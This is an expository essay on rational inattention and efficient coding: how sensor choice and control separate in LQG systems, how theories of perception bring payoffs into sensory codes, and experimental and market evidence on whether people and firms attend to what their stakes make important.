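Tzoumas and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for choosing sensors from a list can guarantee a result within a constant factor of the best. But a simple procedure, which keeps adding the sensor with the largest benefit relative to its cost, matched the best choice in every simulation small enough for them to check. This partly answers the worry that an agent with limited attention could not work out where to direct it.

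### Is it still a separation principle?

Tanaka and colleagues have good reasons to call their result a "sensor-filter-controller separation principle". An engineer can design the three parts one after another and still get the best possible system. The control gain is the same as it would be without a penalty on information. Anyone who has the sensor's specifications can build the filter without knowing what the system is for.

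The classical principle is stronger than this because it lets two people compute K and L without communicating. Here, the person who computes K has to send Θ to the person who designs the sensor. L depends on C and V, which depend on Θ, so the whole process leading from the world to the estimate depends on the goal. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge this when they note that the importance of information depends on the task. Tzoumas and colleagues say more modestly that their version "partially decouples" sensing from control.

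The two descriptions agree on the mathematics and differ only on whether the sensor counts as part of the estimator. As in the classical principle, the best control rule does not depend on the noise, even though the agent now chooses the noise. The classical principle's other claim, that the best estimator does not depend on the goal, survives only for a given sensor. However, the sensor's designer needs only Θ, not Q and R themselves, which limits what anyone could infer about a goal from the sensor.

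A goal-free estimate can also exist inside a system whose final estimate depends on the goal. Tanaka and colleagues extend their design to a controller that relies on noisy physical instruments. The optimal system then has two Kalman filters with a virtual sensor between them. The first filter's gain depends only on the instruments, the dynamics and the noise, so it computes the best estimate the readings allow, whatever the goal. The virtual sensor then discards the less useful part of that estimate, and the second filter works with what remains. If a researcher recorded the estimates of two such systems with different goals, they could find the same procedure at the first stage and different procedures at the next.

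Separation fails in a different place, the control rule itself, when actions affect what an agent can observe, as in the bilinear systems described earlier. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (2025) explains that the controller must then weigh the immediate loss from an action against the information it would bring. In the three-step design, the agent chooses its sensor, but its actions do not affect how much it learns, so K stays the same.

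### When full separation returns

If information is free and unlimited, the sensor can report the state exactly, so Σ is zero and Θ has no errors to weigh. In the version with a list of sensors, separation also returns when the budget covers all of them, because the designer no longer has to choose. Tzoumas and colleagues describe a further case, in which Θ gives equal weight to errors in every direction. Minimising the loss is then the same as minimising the total squared error, so the best sensors for the goal are also the best for plain estimation.

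A fixed capacity limit and a single variable are also enough. Luo and Young (2014), in *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention*, show that with κ bits per period, the error variance and the filter gain are

Σ = W / (2^(2κ) − A²)

L = 1 − 2^(−2κ)

Neither formula contains payoffs, because the agent has only one variable to track and any goal that depends on that variable is best served by the smallest possible error. The formulas require 2^(2κ) > A², since otherwise the agent takes in too little information to keep its error bounded.

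The thermometer in the original thermostat example delivered exactly half a bit per period. If the relaxed and fussy owners could each choose any thermometer with that capacity, both would choose the same one, with V = 2 and L = 0.5.

The result changes if they pay for each bit. For a single decision about a variable with variance σ², an agent with stakes weight w minimises wD + (λ/2) log₂(σ²/D), where D is its remaining squared error. The solution is

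D = min(σ², λ / (2w ln 2))

This is the one-variable case of a general rule that Afrouzi and Yang (2021) derive in *Dynamic Rational Inattention and the Phillips Curve* for agents who pay for information. At the earlier price of 0.69 per bit, an agent with a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.25 acquires no information, so its error stays at 1. With a fixed capacity of half a bit, its error would be 0.5 regardless of the weight.

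A thermostat has to decide repeatedly, and what it learns today is still partly useful tomorrow. If each owner pays 5.55 per bit and minimises the long-run cost, they choose different thermometers:

| | Relaxed owner (Θ = 2) | Fussy owner (Θ = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per period | 0.5 | 1 |
| Thermometer noise V | 2 | 0.44 |
| Filter gain L | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Remaining error variance | 1 | 0.33 |

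The filter gain now depends on who owns the room. If the owners applied the single-decision formula in every period, they would accept error variances of 2 and 0.44, because they would ignore the future value of what they learn.

The minimum in the formula also allows an agent to stop acquiring information for a time. Afrouzi and Yang study a seller whose ideal price depends on two changing quantities. If a sudden burst of knowledge cuts the seller's uncertainty to 1% of its usual level, the seller acquires no information in the first period afterward and starts again in the second, once its uncertainty has grown enough.

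Fixed capacity restores separation only when there is a single variable. Suppose one controller manages both owners' rooms and can take in a total of 1.5 bits per period. It should allocate half a bit to the relaxed owner's room and one bit to the fussy owner's. The extra loss is then 5 per period, compared with 6 for an equal split. If the owners swap rooms, the thermometers should swap too. Luo and Young likewise find that preferences help determine the filter gain when there are several variables.

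They also argue that a price on information fits some economic data better than a fixed limit does. Consumption varies more relative to income in emerging economies than in developed ones, and their model of saving reproduces this difference better with a price. This evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the single-variable exception may not apply even when there is only one variable to track.

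Some of the information an agent needs is the same for every goal that requires a stable system. In the four-variable example, as the tolerated cost rises without limit, the number of bits per step falls towards 1.169, not zero. This minimum depends only on A, which determines how quickly the system would diverge without control. At a tolerated cost of 80, the agent uses 1.602 bits per step, most of which any such goal would require.

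### Without linear dynamics and quadratic payoffs

In more general problems, the average state is not enough to act on. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) describes a weaker separation that still holds if the estimate is the whole probability distribution over states, given everything the controller has observed. An agent can then update its beliefs without referring to its payoffs, as in expected-utility theory. But both this result and the classical one take the sensor as given.

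Steiner, Stewart and Matějka (2017), in *Rational Inattention Dynamics*, let the agent choose its signals. The state can follow any random process, the agent picks one of a few actions each period, and payoffs can depend on the whole history. Each bit of information lowers the agent's payoff by a fixed amount. They prove that, as with single decisions, the agent needs at most one signal for each action, so its past actions and any free information determine its beliefs.

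For a single decision, Steiner and colleagues give the agent's belief about the state x after it has picked option i:

p(x | i) = p(x) · 2^(vᵢ(x)/λ) / Σⱼ P(j) · 2^(vⱼ(x)/λ)

Here p(x) is the initial belief, vᵢ(x) is the payoff of option i in state x, and P(j) is how often the agent picks option j overall. For the traveller who takes the bus, the formula gives the same two-thirds chance of a fast bus as before. The formula for the belief includes the payoffs. It still follows Bayes' rule, but it combines the choice of signal and the updating in one expression, whereas the LQG solution keeps the sensor and the filter separate.

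With many periods, the same formula applies if each payoff includes the value of the future that follows from the action. Steiner and colleagues prove that the agent can treat the future value of each history as fixed when it decides what to learn, even though today's learning changes tomorrow's beliefs. The problem therefore reduces to a series of single-period decisions.

They apply this to an agent that has to match its action to one of two states in each of two periods. A correct match pays 1, and each bit of information costs 0.69. If the probability that the state changes between periods is below about 0.16, the agent gathers information only in the first period and then repeats its action. With a probability of 0.1, for example, it is right 86% of the time in the first period and 79% in the second. An observer might conclude that the agent dislikes change, when it is only saving on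 information. Doubling the prize lowers the threshold to about 0.10. If the probability of change is 0.13, only an agent playing for the larger prize gathers information again in the second period.

Payoffs can also change how often an agent checks whether it needs to act. The economist John Rust studied how a bus company decides when to replace engines. Steiner and colleagues point out that a higher engine price would discourage the company both from buying a new engine and from checking whether it needs one. A standard model that leaves out the effect on checking would underestimate how much demand falls.

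Outside the LQG problem, the control rule can also depend on the information limit. In another of their examples, the state stays fixed, waiting is costly, and the agent can take in only a limited amount of information per period before it commits to an action. The average delay is longest when this limit is intermediate, because an agent that learns very slowly gains little by waiting and one that learns very quickly soon has little left to learn. Two agents with the same payoffs and the same current belief may therefore act differently, because one expects to learn more in the next period.

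## How do theories of perception bring payoffs in?

Psychologists and neuroscientists study the same kind of scarcity in the senses, which receive far more detail than the nervous system can pass on. Their theories differ on whether and how an animal's goals affect which details get through.

### Precision follows frequency

The oldest of these theories, efficient coding, goes back to the psychologist Fred Attneave and the neuroscientist Horace Barlow in the 1950s and 1960s. The usual version is that a sensory system should convey as much information as its limited resources allow about the stimuli it meets. It should therefore be more precise about common stimuli than rare ones.

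Suppose a monkey judges fruit by weight, on a scale from 0 to 100 grams. Light fruit, below 50 grams, makes up 80% of what it finds, and heavy fruit the other 20%, with weights spread evenly within each group. The density f(s), which measures how common each weight s is, is therefore four times as high for light fruit. Suppose the monkey's senses can divide the scale into 100 distinguishable steps, each as wide as the typical error at that point. The most informative arrangement uses every step equally often, so 80 steps go to light fruit and 20 to heavy fruit. The typical error is then 0.63 grams for light fruit and 2.5 grams for heavy fruit.

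Researchers usually express precision as Fisher information, J(s), which for small errors is 1 divided by the squared typical error. In this example, light fruit is 4 times as common, so J(s) is 4², or 16, times as high for it. Morais and Pillow (2018), in *Power-law efficient neural codes provide general link between perceptual bias and discriminability*, give the general rule that J(s) is proportional to f(s)² when a code maximises information and the resource limit is on the total of √J(s). That total is the number of steps in this example.

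Unlike the limit in rational inattention, this one does not apply to mutual information itself. If it did, every code that used the full capacity would be equally informative, and the theory would give no basis for choosing between them.

The rule contains no payoffs, so efficient coding makes perception even more independent of goals than the separation principle does. In LQG control, only the estimator has to be independent of the goal, while in efficient coding the encoder is too. Goals can still affect perception indirectly, as they did for the thermostat's two owners. A monkey that prefers heavy fruit may spend its days in trees where heavy fruit is common, which changes f(s).

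### Information about what?

A transcript of a speech takes far fewer bits than a recording and preserves every word, but it is useless for recognising the speaker's voice. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, use speech to argue that nobody can say how good a compression is without saying what it is for. They therefore bring in a second variable. If X is the signal and Y is the variable that matters, the best compressed representation X̃ is the one that minimises

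I(X̃; X) − β I(X̃; Y)

The first term measures how much information the representation keeps about the signal, and the second measures how much it contains about Y. β sets how much detail about the signal is worth keeping to gain one bit of information about Y. If β is zero, the best representation lumps all signals together, and as β rises, it can become arbitrarily detailed.

Tishby and colleagues show that the solution assigns signal x to representation x̃ with probability

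p(x̃ | x) ∝ p(x̃) · exp(−β D[p(y | x) ‖ p(y | x̃)])

Here D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much a forecast of Y based on the representation differs from one based on the signal itself. The equation has the same form as Matějka and McKay's formula for choosing among options, but with the mismatch between forecasts in place of the payoff. Signals that lead to the same forecast of Y are encoded in the same way, just as the traveller did not distinguish roadworks from engine faults.

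Goals enter this theory only through the choice of Y. Suppose a bird looks at a garden once an hour and sees whether the sky is cloudy and whether the feeder is full. The sky rarely changes between looks, while someone fills or empties the feeder at random. The best one-bit summary of what the bird sees is the state of the sky if Y is the next view of the garden, but the state of the feeder if Y is what the bird can eat now. A bottleneck trained to predict the future would therefore keep different information from the same view than one trained to predict reward.

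The size of the reward doesn't affect the bottleneck. If a full feeder held ten times as much seed, its state would still carry one bit about the reward. A bottleneck also treats small and disastrous mistakes alike unless Y distinguishes them. Suppose the grass is equally likely to hide a tiger, a lion or only a bush, Y is which of the three is there, and the representation can take only two values. Grouping tigers with lions then preserves 0.92 bits about Y, and so does grouping tigers with bushes. If Y is instead whether to run away, only the first grouping preserves all the information about Y.

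### The cost of a mistake

The example of tigers and bushes comes from *The evolution of lossy compression* (Marzen and DeDeo, 2017), where the distortion measure d(x, x̂) is the fitness an organism loses by taking state x for state x̂. The organism minimises D + r/β, where D is the average loss, r is the mutual information between the world and the percept, and 1/β is the weight on each bit. This is rational inattention with biological fitness as the payoff. An animal loses a lot of fitness by taking a tiger for a bush but almost none by taking it for a lion, so a well-adapted animal may have one percept for both cats.

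Marzen and DeDeo also ask how much perception an animal needs as its world becomes more complex. They assign a random loss to each possible mistake and increase the number of states. If the animal can tolerate an average loss above the smallest loss a mistake can cause, the number of bits it needs levels off. A fixed number of percepts is enough, because almost any new state can be represented by one of them with little loss. If the animal must keep its average loss below that threshold, the number of bits keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of states.

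The cognitive scientist Chris R. Sims (not the economist Christopher Sims) has applied the same mathematics to people. His *Rate-distortion theory and human perception* (2016) treats perception as a channel that minimises the loss from errors within a capacity limit. In *Efficient coding explains the universal law of generalization in human perception* (2018), he derives the prediction that confusion between two stimuli falls exponentially with the loss from confusing them. Roger Shepard, another cognitive scientist, had proposed that it falls exponentially with their distance in a mental space. Sims's objective is to minimise loss rather than to maximise information, so "efficient coding" in his title differs from the efficient coding described above.

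Payoffs also affect how precisely the monkey should judge fruit. Suppose it has to choose the heavier of two pieces drawn at random, and σ(s) is its typical error near weight s. Most mistakes involve two pieces of similar weight, so the number of mistakes near s is proportional to f(s)² σ(s). If an experimenter gives the monkey the same treat for every correct choice, only this number matters. But if the monkey eats the fruit it chooses, it loses the difference in weight with each mistake. That difference is typically about as large as σ(s), so the loss near s is proportional to f(s)² σ(s)².

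With a fixed number of steps, the monkey makes the fewest mistakes when σ(s) is proportional to 1/f(s), and loses the least fruit when σ(s) is proportional to 1/f(s)^(2/3). Both solutions belong to the family of power-law codes that Morais and Pillow describe:

J(s) ∝ k f(s)^q

Here k is the amount of resources available and q determines how strongly precision follows frequency. Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, show that q is 2 when the goal is to minimize mistakes or maximize information, and 4/3 when the goal is to minimize lost reward. Heng, Woodford and Polania (2020), in *Efficient sampling and noisy decisions*, find the same power of two thirds in a different model, whose processing units can only be on or off.

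| | Same treat for each correct choice (q = 2) | Monkey eats its choice (q = 4/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for light and heavy fruit | 80 and 20 | 72 and 28 |
| Typical error, light fruit | 0.63 g | 0.70 g |
| Typical error, heavy fruit | 2.5 g | 1.76 g |
| Information conveyed | 4.60 bits | 4.57 bits |
| Mistakes per 1,000 choices | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| Fruit lost per 1,000 choices, if the monkey eats its choice | 10.0 g | 8.7 g |

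(The last three rows are approximations for small errors.) With the code in the first column, only a fifth of the mistakes involve heavy fruit, but they account for half of the lost weight because the monkey judges heavy fruit so coarsely that it can confuse pieces several grams apart. Lowering q moves steps to the heavy fruit, where mistakes lose more weight, but adds a few more mistakes that lose little.

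Heavy fruit gains precision here because it is rare, not because it is valuable. If light fruit were the rare kind, it would gain the extra steps. It can even be best to encode the most rewarding stimuli less precisely. Schaffner and colleagues consider a reward that peaks in the middle of a scale, as with salt in food, where both too little and too much are harmful. The best code they find is less precise around the ideal amount than on either side of it. Near a peak the reward hardly changes, so small mistakes there lose little reward.

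### Attention that follows belief

These codes are fixed once the animal has adapted to its surroundings, but attention can shift within seconds. Młynarski and Tkačik (2022), in *Efficient coding theory of dynamic attentional modulation*, model a visual system that readjusts its encoder at every moment. It has 512 neurons, each responding to one feature of an image and staying silent below an adjustable threshold. The system predicts the next image from its current beliefs, then sets the thresholds to minimise the expected error in its inferences plus a penalty on neural activity. When the image arrives, it updates its beliefs and repeats the process.

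Młynarski and Tkačik give the system three tasks: detecting whether a tree is present, locating a moving target, and judging whether an image is mostly horizontal or vertical. Silencing neurons irrelevant to the task can greatly reduce activity without making the inferences less accurate.

As in the bottleneck, the goal affects the encoder by determining which variable the system has to infer. But the encoder also depends on what the system currently believes. Two systems looking for the same target would set their thresholds differently if they expected it in different places, so they could encode the same scene differently. By contrast, the sensors in Tanaka and colleagues' version of LQG can be designed before any readings arrive, so differences between them reflect the goal, the dynamics and the noise.

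### A cost for every mistake

If researchers can choose the cost function freely, they can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In theories that minimise average cost under a limit on mutual information, the best code satisfies

p(x̂ | x) ∝ p(x̂) · exp(−β d(x, x̂))

This equation can be solved for the costs:

d(x, x̂) = (1/β) ln[p(x̂) / p(x̂ | x)] + a(x)

The term a(x) can be anything, because it adds the same amount to every response to x. So any table of confusions is optimal for some set of payoffs. *To Code, or Not to Code* (Gastpar, Rimoldi and Vetterli, 2003) gives exact conditions of this kind for communication systems in general.

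Suppose a listener hears soft and loud tones equally often, and mistakes 5% of soft tones for loud and 20% of loud tones for soft. By this formula, the listener is behaving optimally if the first mistake lowers the listener's payoff about 1.6 times as much as the second. If the two error rates were swapped, the listener would still be optimal, with the payoff losses swapped too. No error rates between 0 and 100% could refute the theory.

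Similarly, we can't tell what a power-law code is for from a measured value of q unless we already know what limits the code. Morais and Pillow show that q = 1/(a + b), where a depends on the objective and b on how the resource limit is defined. The values for the monkey assume b = ½, so maximising information (a = 0) gives q = 2 and minimising lost fruit (a = ¼) gives q = 4/3. But if b = ¾, maximising information also gives q = 4/3.

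Research on blowflies illustrates the difficulty. In 1981, Simon Laughlin published measurements of how cells in the blowfly's visual system respond to contrast, and of how often different contrasts occur in the fly's surroundings. Biologists came to regard this as the first demonstration of efficient coding. Schaffner and colleagues found that the reward-maximising code matches the cells' responses almost perfectly, with no adjustable parameters, and better than the information-maximising code does. But the match assumes a simple, steadily increasing relationship between contrast and reward, and nobody knows how contrast relates to a blowfly's fitness. Schaffner and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. The same responses would also be optimal for a fly that only wanted to estimate contrast, if its penalty grew with the square root of the error.

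*Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* shows that, for a broad family of models with small sensory noise, researchers can still recover the encoder's precision, J(s), from behaviour without knowing the observer's loss function. They cannot always separate the loss function from the observer's prior beliefs, because different combinations of the two can fit the same data equally well.

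### Changing the payoffs alone

An experimenter can avoid these problems by changing the payoffs while keeping the stimuli and their frequencies the same. For example, the monkey could first get the same treat for every correct choice and later get to eat the fruit it chooses. Because the experimenter sets the payoffs, the theorist can no longer adjust the cost function to fit the data, and the theory has to predict the new pattern of precision in advance. If the limits of the nervous system are the same in both conditions, a change in q must come from the objective.

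| Change | Information-maximising code | Information bottleneck | Payoff-based code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fruit becomes more common | Precision shifts | Precision usually shifts | Precision shifts |
| Monkey eats its choice instead of getting a treat | No change | Changes only if Y changes | Precision shifts towards rare fruit |
| All payoffs double | No change | No change | No change with a fixed limit, more precision with a price |

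Changing what the monkey eats distinguishes the theories, but only if some weights are more common than others. If all weights were equally common, f(s) would be constant and every value of q would give the same code. Many studies of efficient coding rely instead on changing the frequencies, which does little to distinguish the theories.

The monkey may also try harder when it can eat the fruit. This would raise k and improve its judgments across the whole scale. If q fell and k stayed the same, its judgments of rare stimuli would improve but those of common ones would get worse. The strongest evidence for a fall in q would therefore be an increase in the monkey's typical error for light fruit, from 0.63 to 0.70 grams. Detecting a difference this small would take many trials.

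Chris Sims reanalysed an older experiment in which people identified tones by loudness. The costs he inferred from their errors were lopsided only when the experimenter charged more for overestimates than for underestimates. This partly answers the objection that costs can be chosen to fit any data, since the inferred costs changed with the real ones. But people could make the same errors if they heard the tones as before and gave lower answers to avoid the higher charge. Experiments on whether payoffs change perception itself have to rule this out.

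A code whose precision does not change with the payoffs does not necessarily maximise information. Heng and colleagues point out that an animal has to learn how common each stimulus is before it can adapt to the frequencies, and that learning this in detail is demanding. A less demanding method, decision by sampling, compares each new stimulus with a few remembered ones and counts how many it exceeds. Its precision depends on frequencies and not on payoffs, but follows a different pattern from that of the information-maximising code. In Heng and colleagues' calculations, choices based on it are nearly as good as those based on the best code. Precision might also stay the same because the animal has not had time to adapt. The theory that Schaffner and colleagues tested describes the code an animal should end up with, not how long adapting takes.

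## Do people and firms attend to what their payoffs make important?

Economists can't directly observe the signals that an agent acts on, so they test rational inattention through choices. If an experimenter knows the true state of the world in every trial, a person's mistakes reveal a lot about what they learned. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2014; final version 2015), Caplin and Dean derive two conditions that choices must meet if people acquire information optimally.

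### Two conditions on choices

The first condition, No Improving Action Switches (NIAS), tests how well people use the information they have. The experimenter takes all the trials in which a person chose a given option and checks whether a different option would have paid more on average. In the earlier example, a traveller can take a bus, worth 1 if fast and 0 if slow, or a train that is always worth ½. If the bus is slow on two thirds of the days the traveller takes it, it is worth only ⅓ on average on those days. The traveller would do better to take the train on all of them, so the choices violate NIAS.

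The second condition, No Improving Attention Cycles (NIAC), compares attention across several problems. Caplin and Dean give an example with two equally likely states. In one problem, a correct choice pays 10 in the first state and 20 in the second, and the person is right two thirds of the time. In another, a correct choice pays 10 in either state, and the person is right three quarters of the time. The average payoffs are 10 and 7.5, or 17.5 in total. If the person had swapped the two ways of paying attention, the average payoffs would have been 11.25 and 6.67, or 17.92 in total. The total cost of attention would have been the same, so no cost function can explain the original choices. The earlier inequality about two agents' sensors rests on the same argument.

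NIAS tests only whether people make good use of a signal once they have it, which is the part of the separation that survives. NIAC tests how they choose the signal, where the separation fails. Caplin and Dean prove that any choices satisfying both conditions could have been made by someone who weighed payoffs against some cost of information.

However, someone whose attention stays the same whatever the reward also passes both tests. NIAC rules out attention that responds to payoffs in the wrong way, but it doesn't require any response. To show that payoffs affect what people perceive, researchers have to find that attention changes when payoffs do.

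### Red and blue balls

Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, report experiments in which people look at a screen of 100 red and blue balls. In the simplest version, either 49 or 51 of the balls are red, and the best choice depends on which. Participants had no time limit, and a few counted every ball. The others could have done the same, so they made mistakes mostly because they were unwilling to put in more effort.

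Dean and Neligh give people a choice like the one the traveller faced when a new option appeared. People see a screen with either 49 or 51 red balls and choose between two options. Option A always pays 50 points, where each point is a 1% chance of winning $20. Option B pays 52 or 55 points if there are 51 red balls, but only 30 or 40 if there are 49. With just these two options, people have little reason to study the screen. Dean and Neligh then add option C, which pays 100 points if there are 49 red balls and nothing if there are 51.

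According to the 2018 working paper, adding C raised the share of people choosing B from 28.3% to 55.6% when there were 51 red balls. When there were 49, the share rose only from 4.8% to 6.6%. Like the traveller with the bus, people who checked whether C would pay often noticed that B was the right choice.

This result is hard to explain without a change in attention. It is inconsistent with random utility models and with signal detection theory, a standard account of perception in psychology in which people receive a signal of fixed quality and make the best use of it. However, the experiment had only 28 participants, and 39% of them individually showed a statistically significant effect. With one of the four sets of payoffs, the increase was only from 50.6% to 59.8%.

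A second experiment varied the reward for saying correctly whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. Each of 52 participants made 50 guesses at each of four rewards: 5, 40, 70 and 95 points towards a $40 prize. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. In the working paper, 81% of participants did not significantly violate either condition, 17% violated only NIAC and 2% violated only NIAS. Some of the 81% may still have broken a condition too slightly or too rarely for these individual tests to detect.

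NIAS is easy to satisfy when the two states are equally likely, but harder when one is more likely, because people then need strong evidence before betting on the other. In a third experiment, Dean and Neligh told participants that one state had a probability of 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%. At 85%, participants who bet against the odds were right about half the time, which is the break-even point. Only 11% of participants significantly violated NIAS at 85%, and at most 2% did at the other probabilities. People therefore used what they had learned fairly well, even when the prior odds changed.

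Other evidence suggests that the estimator is itself faulty. In a preregistered experiment, Bosch-Rosa, Bulutay and Kassner (2025) manipulated overprecision, the tendency to overestimate how accurate one's beliefs are. Overprecise participants updated their beliefs less in response to new information. This mistake in handling signals need not depend on what is at stake.

### How strongly attention responds

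Attention clearly responded to the reward in the ball experiment, but much less than predicted by the mutual-information cost, which economists often call the Shannon cost. If every bit has the same cost, accuracy at one reward determines that cost, and therefore accuracy at every other reward. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the published data, which confirm the rise in accuracy from 67% to 75%. The table compares these data with the Shannon cost's predictions, based on accuracy at either the lowest or the highest reward.

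| Reward in points | Observed accuracy | Prediction from accuracy at 5 points | Prediction from accuracy at 95 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 51% |
| 40 | 71% | 99.6% | 62% |
| 70 | 72% | over 99.9% | 70% |
| 95 | 75% | over 99.9% | 75% |

Average accuracy can hide differences between participants. If half of them always counted and the other half always guessed, average accuracy would be 75% at every reward, even though nobody was 75% accurate. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared each person's accuracy at different rewards. Of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly too slowly with reward to fit the Shannon cost in 66 and too quickly in 8.

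The Shannon cost also failed a test that varied how easy the states were to tell apart while keeping payoffs the same. Participants judged whether the number of red balls was above or below a threshold near 50, and a correct answer always paid $10. Under the Shannon cost, people should treat states with the same payoffs alike, and so make as many mistakes with 60 red balls as with 51. But each additional ball away from an even split raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The cost that best fit Dean and Neligh's data makes similar states harder to distinguish and lets accuracy respond more flexibly to rewards.

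A fixed capacity limit fails in the opposite way. It predicts that when the two states are equally likely and the task is only to identify the right one, people will be equally accurate at every reward. Caplin and colleagues test this with a condition called No Improving Switches (NIS), which says that people should never be able to earn more in one problem by attending as they did in another. The ball experiment violated this condition. When the reward was 5 points, attending as they did for 95 points would have increased people's average winnings from 3.34 to 3.77 points.

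The same test rejected fixed capacity in two other tasks. In one, people judged whether a display contained more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes. Accuracy was 63% for a reward of 1 point, peaked at 69% for 16 points, and was 68% for 32 points. In the other, people had to say how many dots were on a screen, from 38 to 42.

But there was no clear evidence against fixed capacity when people judged the size of an angle, which had five possible values between 35 and 55 degrees. This may be because looking at an angle for longer doesn't make it clearer, whereas people can count dots more carefully. The angle result resembles the single-variable case from LQG control, in which agents with the same fixed capacity choose the same sensor whatever their stakes. There was also no clear evidence against fixed capacity when people checked whether sums were right, but they were already over 80% accurate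 at the lowest reward and had less room to improve.

People differ considerably in how they respond to higher rewards. In the dot experiment, from Dewan and Neligh's *Estimating information cost functions in models of rational inattention* (2020), 81 people each saw 100 screens with rewards from 1 to 100 points. The data for 70 of them were consistent with both NIAS and NIAC, but only 42 of those 70 became detectably more accurate as the reward rose. The other 28 could have been equally attentive throughout. This doesn't mean that payoffs would never affect them, because someone who already counts carefully for 1 point has little room to do better for 100.

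Dewan and Neligh compared several cost functions for the 42 people who responded. The Shannon cost fitted 19 of them best, a fixed cost of looking fitted 10, and two other functions fitted the remaining 13. Someone with a fixed cost guesses when the reward is low and starts counting once it passes a threshold. So the Shannon cost has some use as a description of individuals, but no single formula describes everyone.

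A more recent experiment found a similarly modest response to rewards. In *Attention and Social Learning*, Dasaratha and He (2026) showed 600 people grids of 225 balls, 115 of one colour and 110 of the other. People paid $0.05 for each correct answer were right 63% of the time, and people paid $1.25 were right 69%.

### Learning different things

Most of these experiments raise the reward for getting the whole answer right. They show that people look harder when more is at stake, but not that payoffs change what people look for. Looking harder is a weaker kind of payoff-dependence than that of the two greenhouse growers, who used the same capacity to track different variables.

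The experiment with option C comes closer to testing the central prediction, because the new option changed which facts were worth knowing. Caplin and Dean also changed which states were more important to tell apart, and report that participants shifted their attention to those distinctions. This supports the prediction more directly than a rise in overall accuracy does.

Payoffs can also change how much evidence people want before they act. In *Who Opts In?*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) offered people €2, €6 or €10 to take a gamble that would cost them either nothing or €12, with equal probability. Before deciding, people could look at a list of sums with answers, some of which were wrong. In the standard version, 35 of the 60 answers were correct if the gamble would make a profit, and 25 if it would make a loss. Checking more sums gave a more reliable indication of the outcome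 but took more time and effort.

Someone who cares only about the average payoff should accept the gamble for €2 only if they are at least five-sixths sure it will cost nothing. For €10, being one-sixth sure is enough. A higher payment should therefore make people look for strong reasons to refuse instead of strong reasons to accept.

The payment should also matter more when information is harder to get. With perfect information, people would take the gamble half the time at any of the three payments, whereas with no information they would always refuse €2 and always accept €10. Ambuehl and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the number of sums people had to check. Raising the payment from €2 to €10 increased participation by just under 15 percentage points with 25 sums and by over 45 with 100.

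Higher payments also attracted a larger share of people who found checking the sums burdensome. Differences in attitudes to risk might have explained this. To test that, Ambuehl and colleagues ran a version in which people couldn't choose how much to learn. Instead, a computer counted the correct answers among the first 20 sums and told everyone the result. Higher payments then no longer changed the mix of people, which suggests that the change occurred because people could choose how much to learn.

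### Paying for a better sensor

People who have more to gain from attending to something should be willing to pay more for aids to attention, such as reminders. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?* by asking people how much they would pay for such aids.

In one experiment, 2,306 people could earn a bonus by completing a survey that would open between two days and six weeks later. Three reminder emails raised the completion rate by 29 percentage points when the bonus was $3 or $4, and by 16 points when it was $11 or $12. More people also completed the survey when the bonus was larger. Together, these results suggest that people kept the task in mind better when more money was at stake.

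If reminders raise the chance of earning a bonus by 29 percentage points, then adding a dollar to the bonus makes them worth about 29 cents more. With the smaller bonuses, the amount people were willing to pay for reminders rose by only 7 cents per dollar. With the larger ones, it rose by 2 cents per dollar instead of the expected 16 or so. Bronchetti and colleagues estimate that people underestimated the effect of the reminders by 84%.

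In another experiment, the amount people would pay to make a task easier responded too little to the reward, even after practice. The task was checking sums, and the 1,465 participants could pay for a shorter list or for a more obvious difference between correct and incorrect sums. For each extra dollar of reward, they should have been willing to pay 19 cents more for the shorter list and 26 cents more for the clearer difference. They were actually willing to pay 10 cents more for the shorter list and 1 cent less for the clearer difference. After practice, both figures were 3 cents.

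Bronchetti and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 1,373 students and alumni on an online coding course. Rewards for completing lessons made people more likely to use a planning tool, but again by less than the theory predicts. This time, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out optimal behaviour.

Defenders of the theory usually argue that people behave as if they had learned what is worth attending to. These results only partly support this argument. People respond to stakes in the right direction, but they can still badly misjudge what would improve their attention, even after some practice.

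People also find it hard to judge how payoffs affect other people's attention. In a second part of Dasaratha and He's experiment, only 55% of participants predicted that the better-paid group would be more accurate. Participants then studied a grid themselves, knowing that they would see someone else's answer before giving their final one. They spent less time on the grid when the other person had been paid less, although they should have looked at least as carefully as when the other person had been paid more.

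This result contradicts the posterior-separable cost functions described earlier, at least for people who can choose any kind of information. The way participants combined the two sources also contradicts them. Among participants who had counted for at least 10 seconds, 20% changed their answer when the other person disagreed. These models predict that someone who studies the grid will ignore the other person's guess, because if the guess could overrule their own conclusion, some of the attention they spent reaching it would have been wasted.

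### Prices, taxes and inflation

Firms offer a harder test, because no experimenter tells them which facts matter. In *Optimal Sticky Prices under Rational Inattention* (2009), Maćkowiak and Wiederholt model firms that divide limited attention between their own circumstances and the economy as a whole. When they calibrate the model to match the large average price change in real data, the firms give 94% of their attention to their own circumstances. Their prices therefore respond quickly to those circumstances but slowly to changes in monetary policy.

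The 94% comes from the model, not from measuring what managers look at. The predicted difference in speed is easier to check. Maćkowiak, Wiederholt and Emanuel Moench studied price indices for individual sectors in *Sectoral Price Data and Models of Price Setting* (2009). Within a month, the median sector's price index completed all of its long-run response to a shock affecting only that sector, but only 15% of its long-run response to a shock affecting the whole economy. A cost of changing prices could not easily explain this gap on its own, because it would slow both responses.

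This supports limited attention more than payoff-dependence. Sector-specific conditions are more volatile than the wider economy, so a firm that only wanted to minimise its total error, with equal weight on every variable, would also concentrate on them. Isolating the role of payoffs requires comparing cases where the stakes differ but the volatility is the same.

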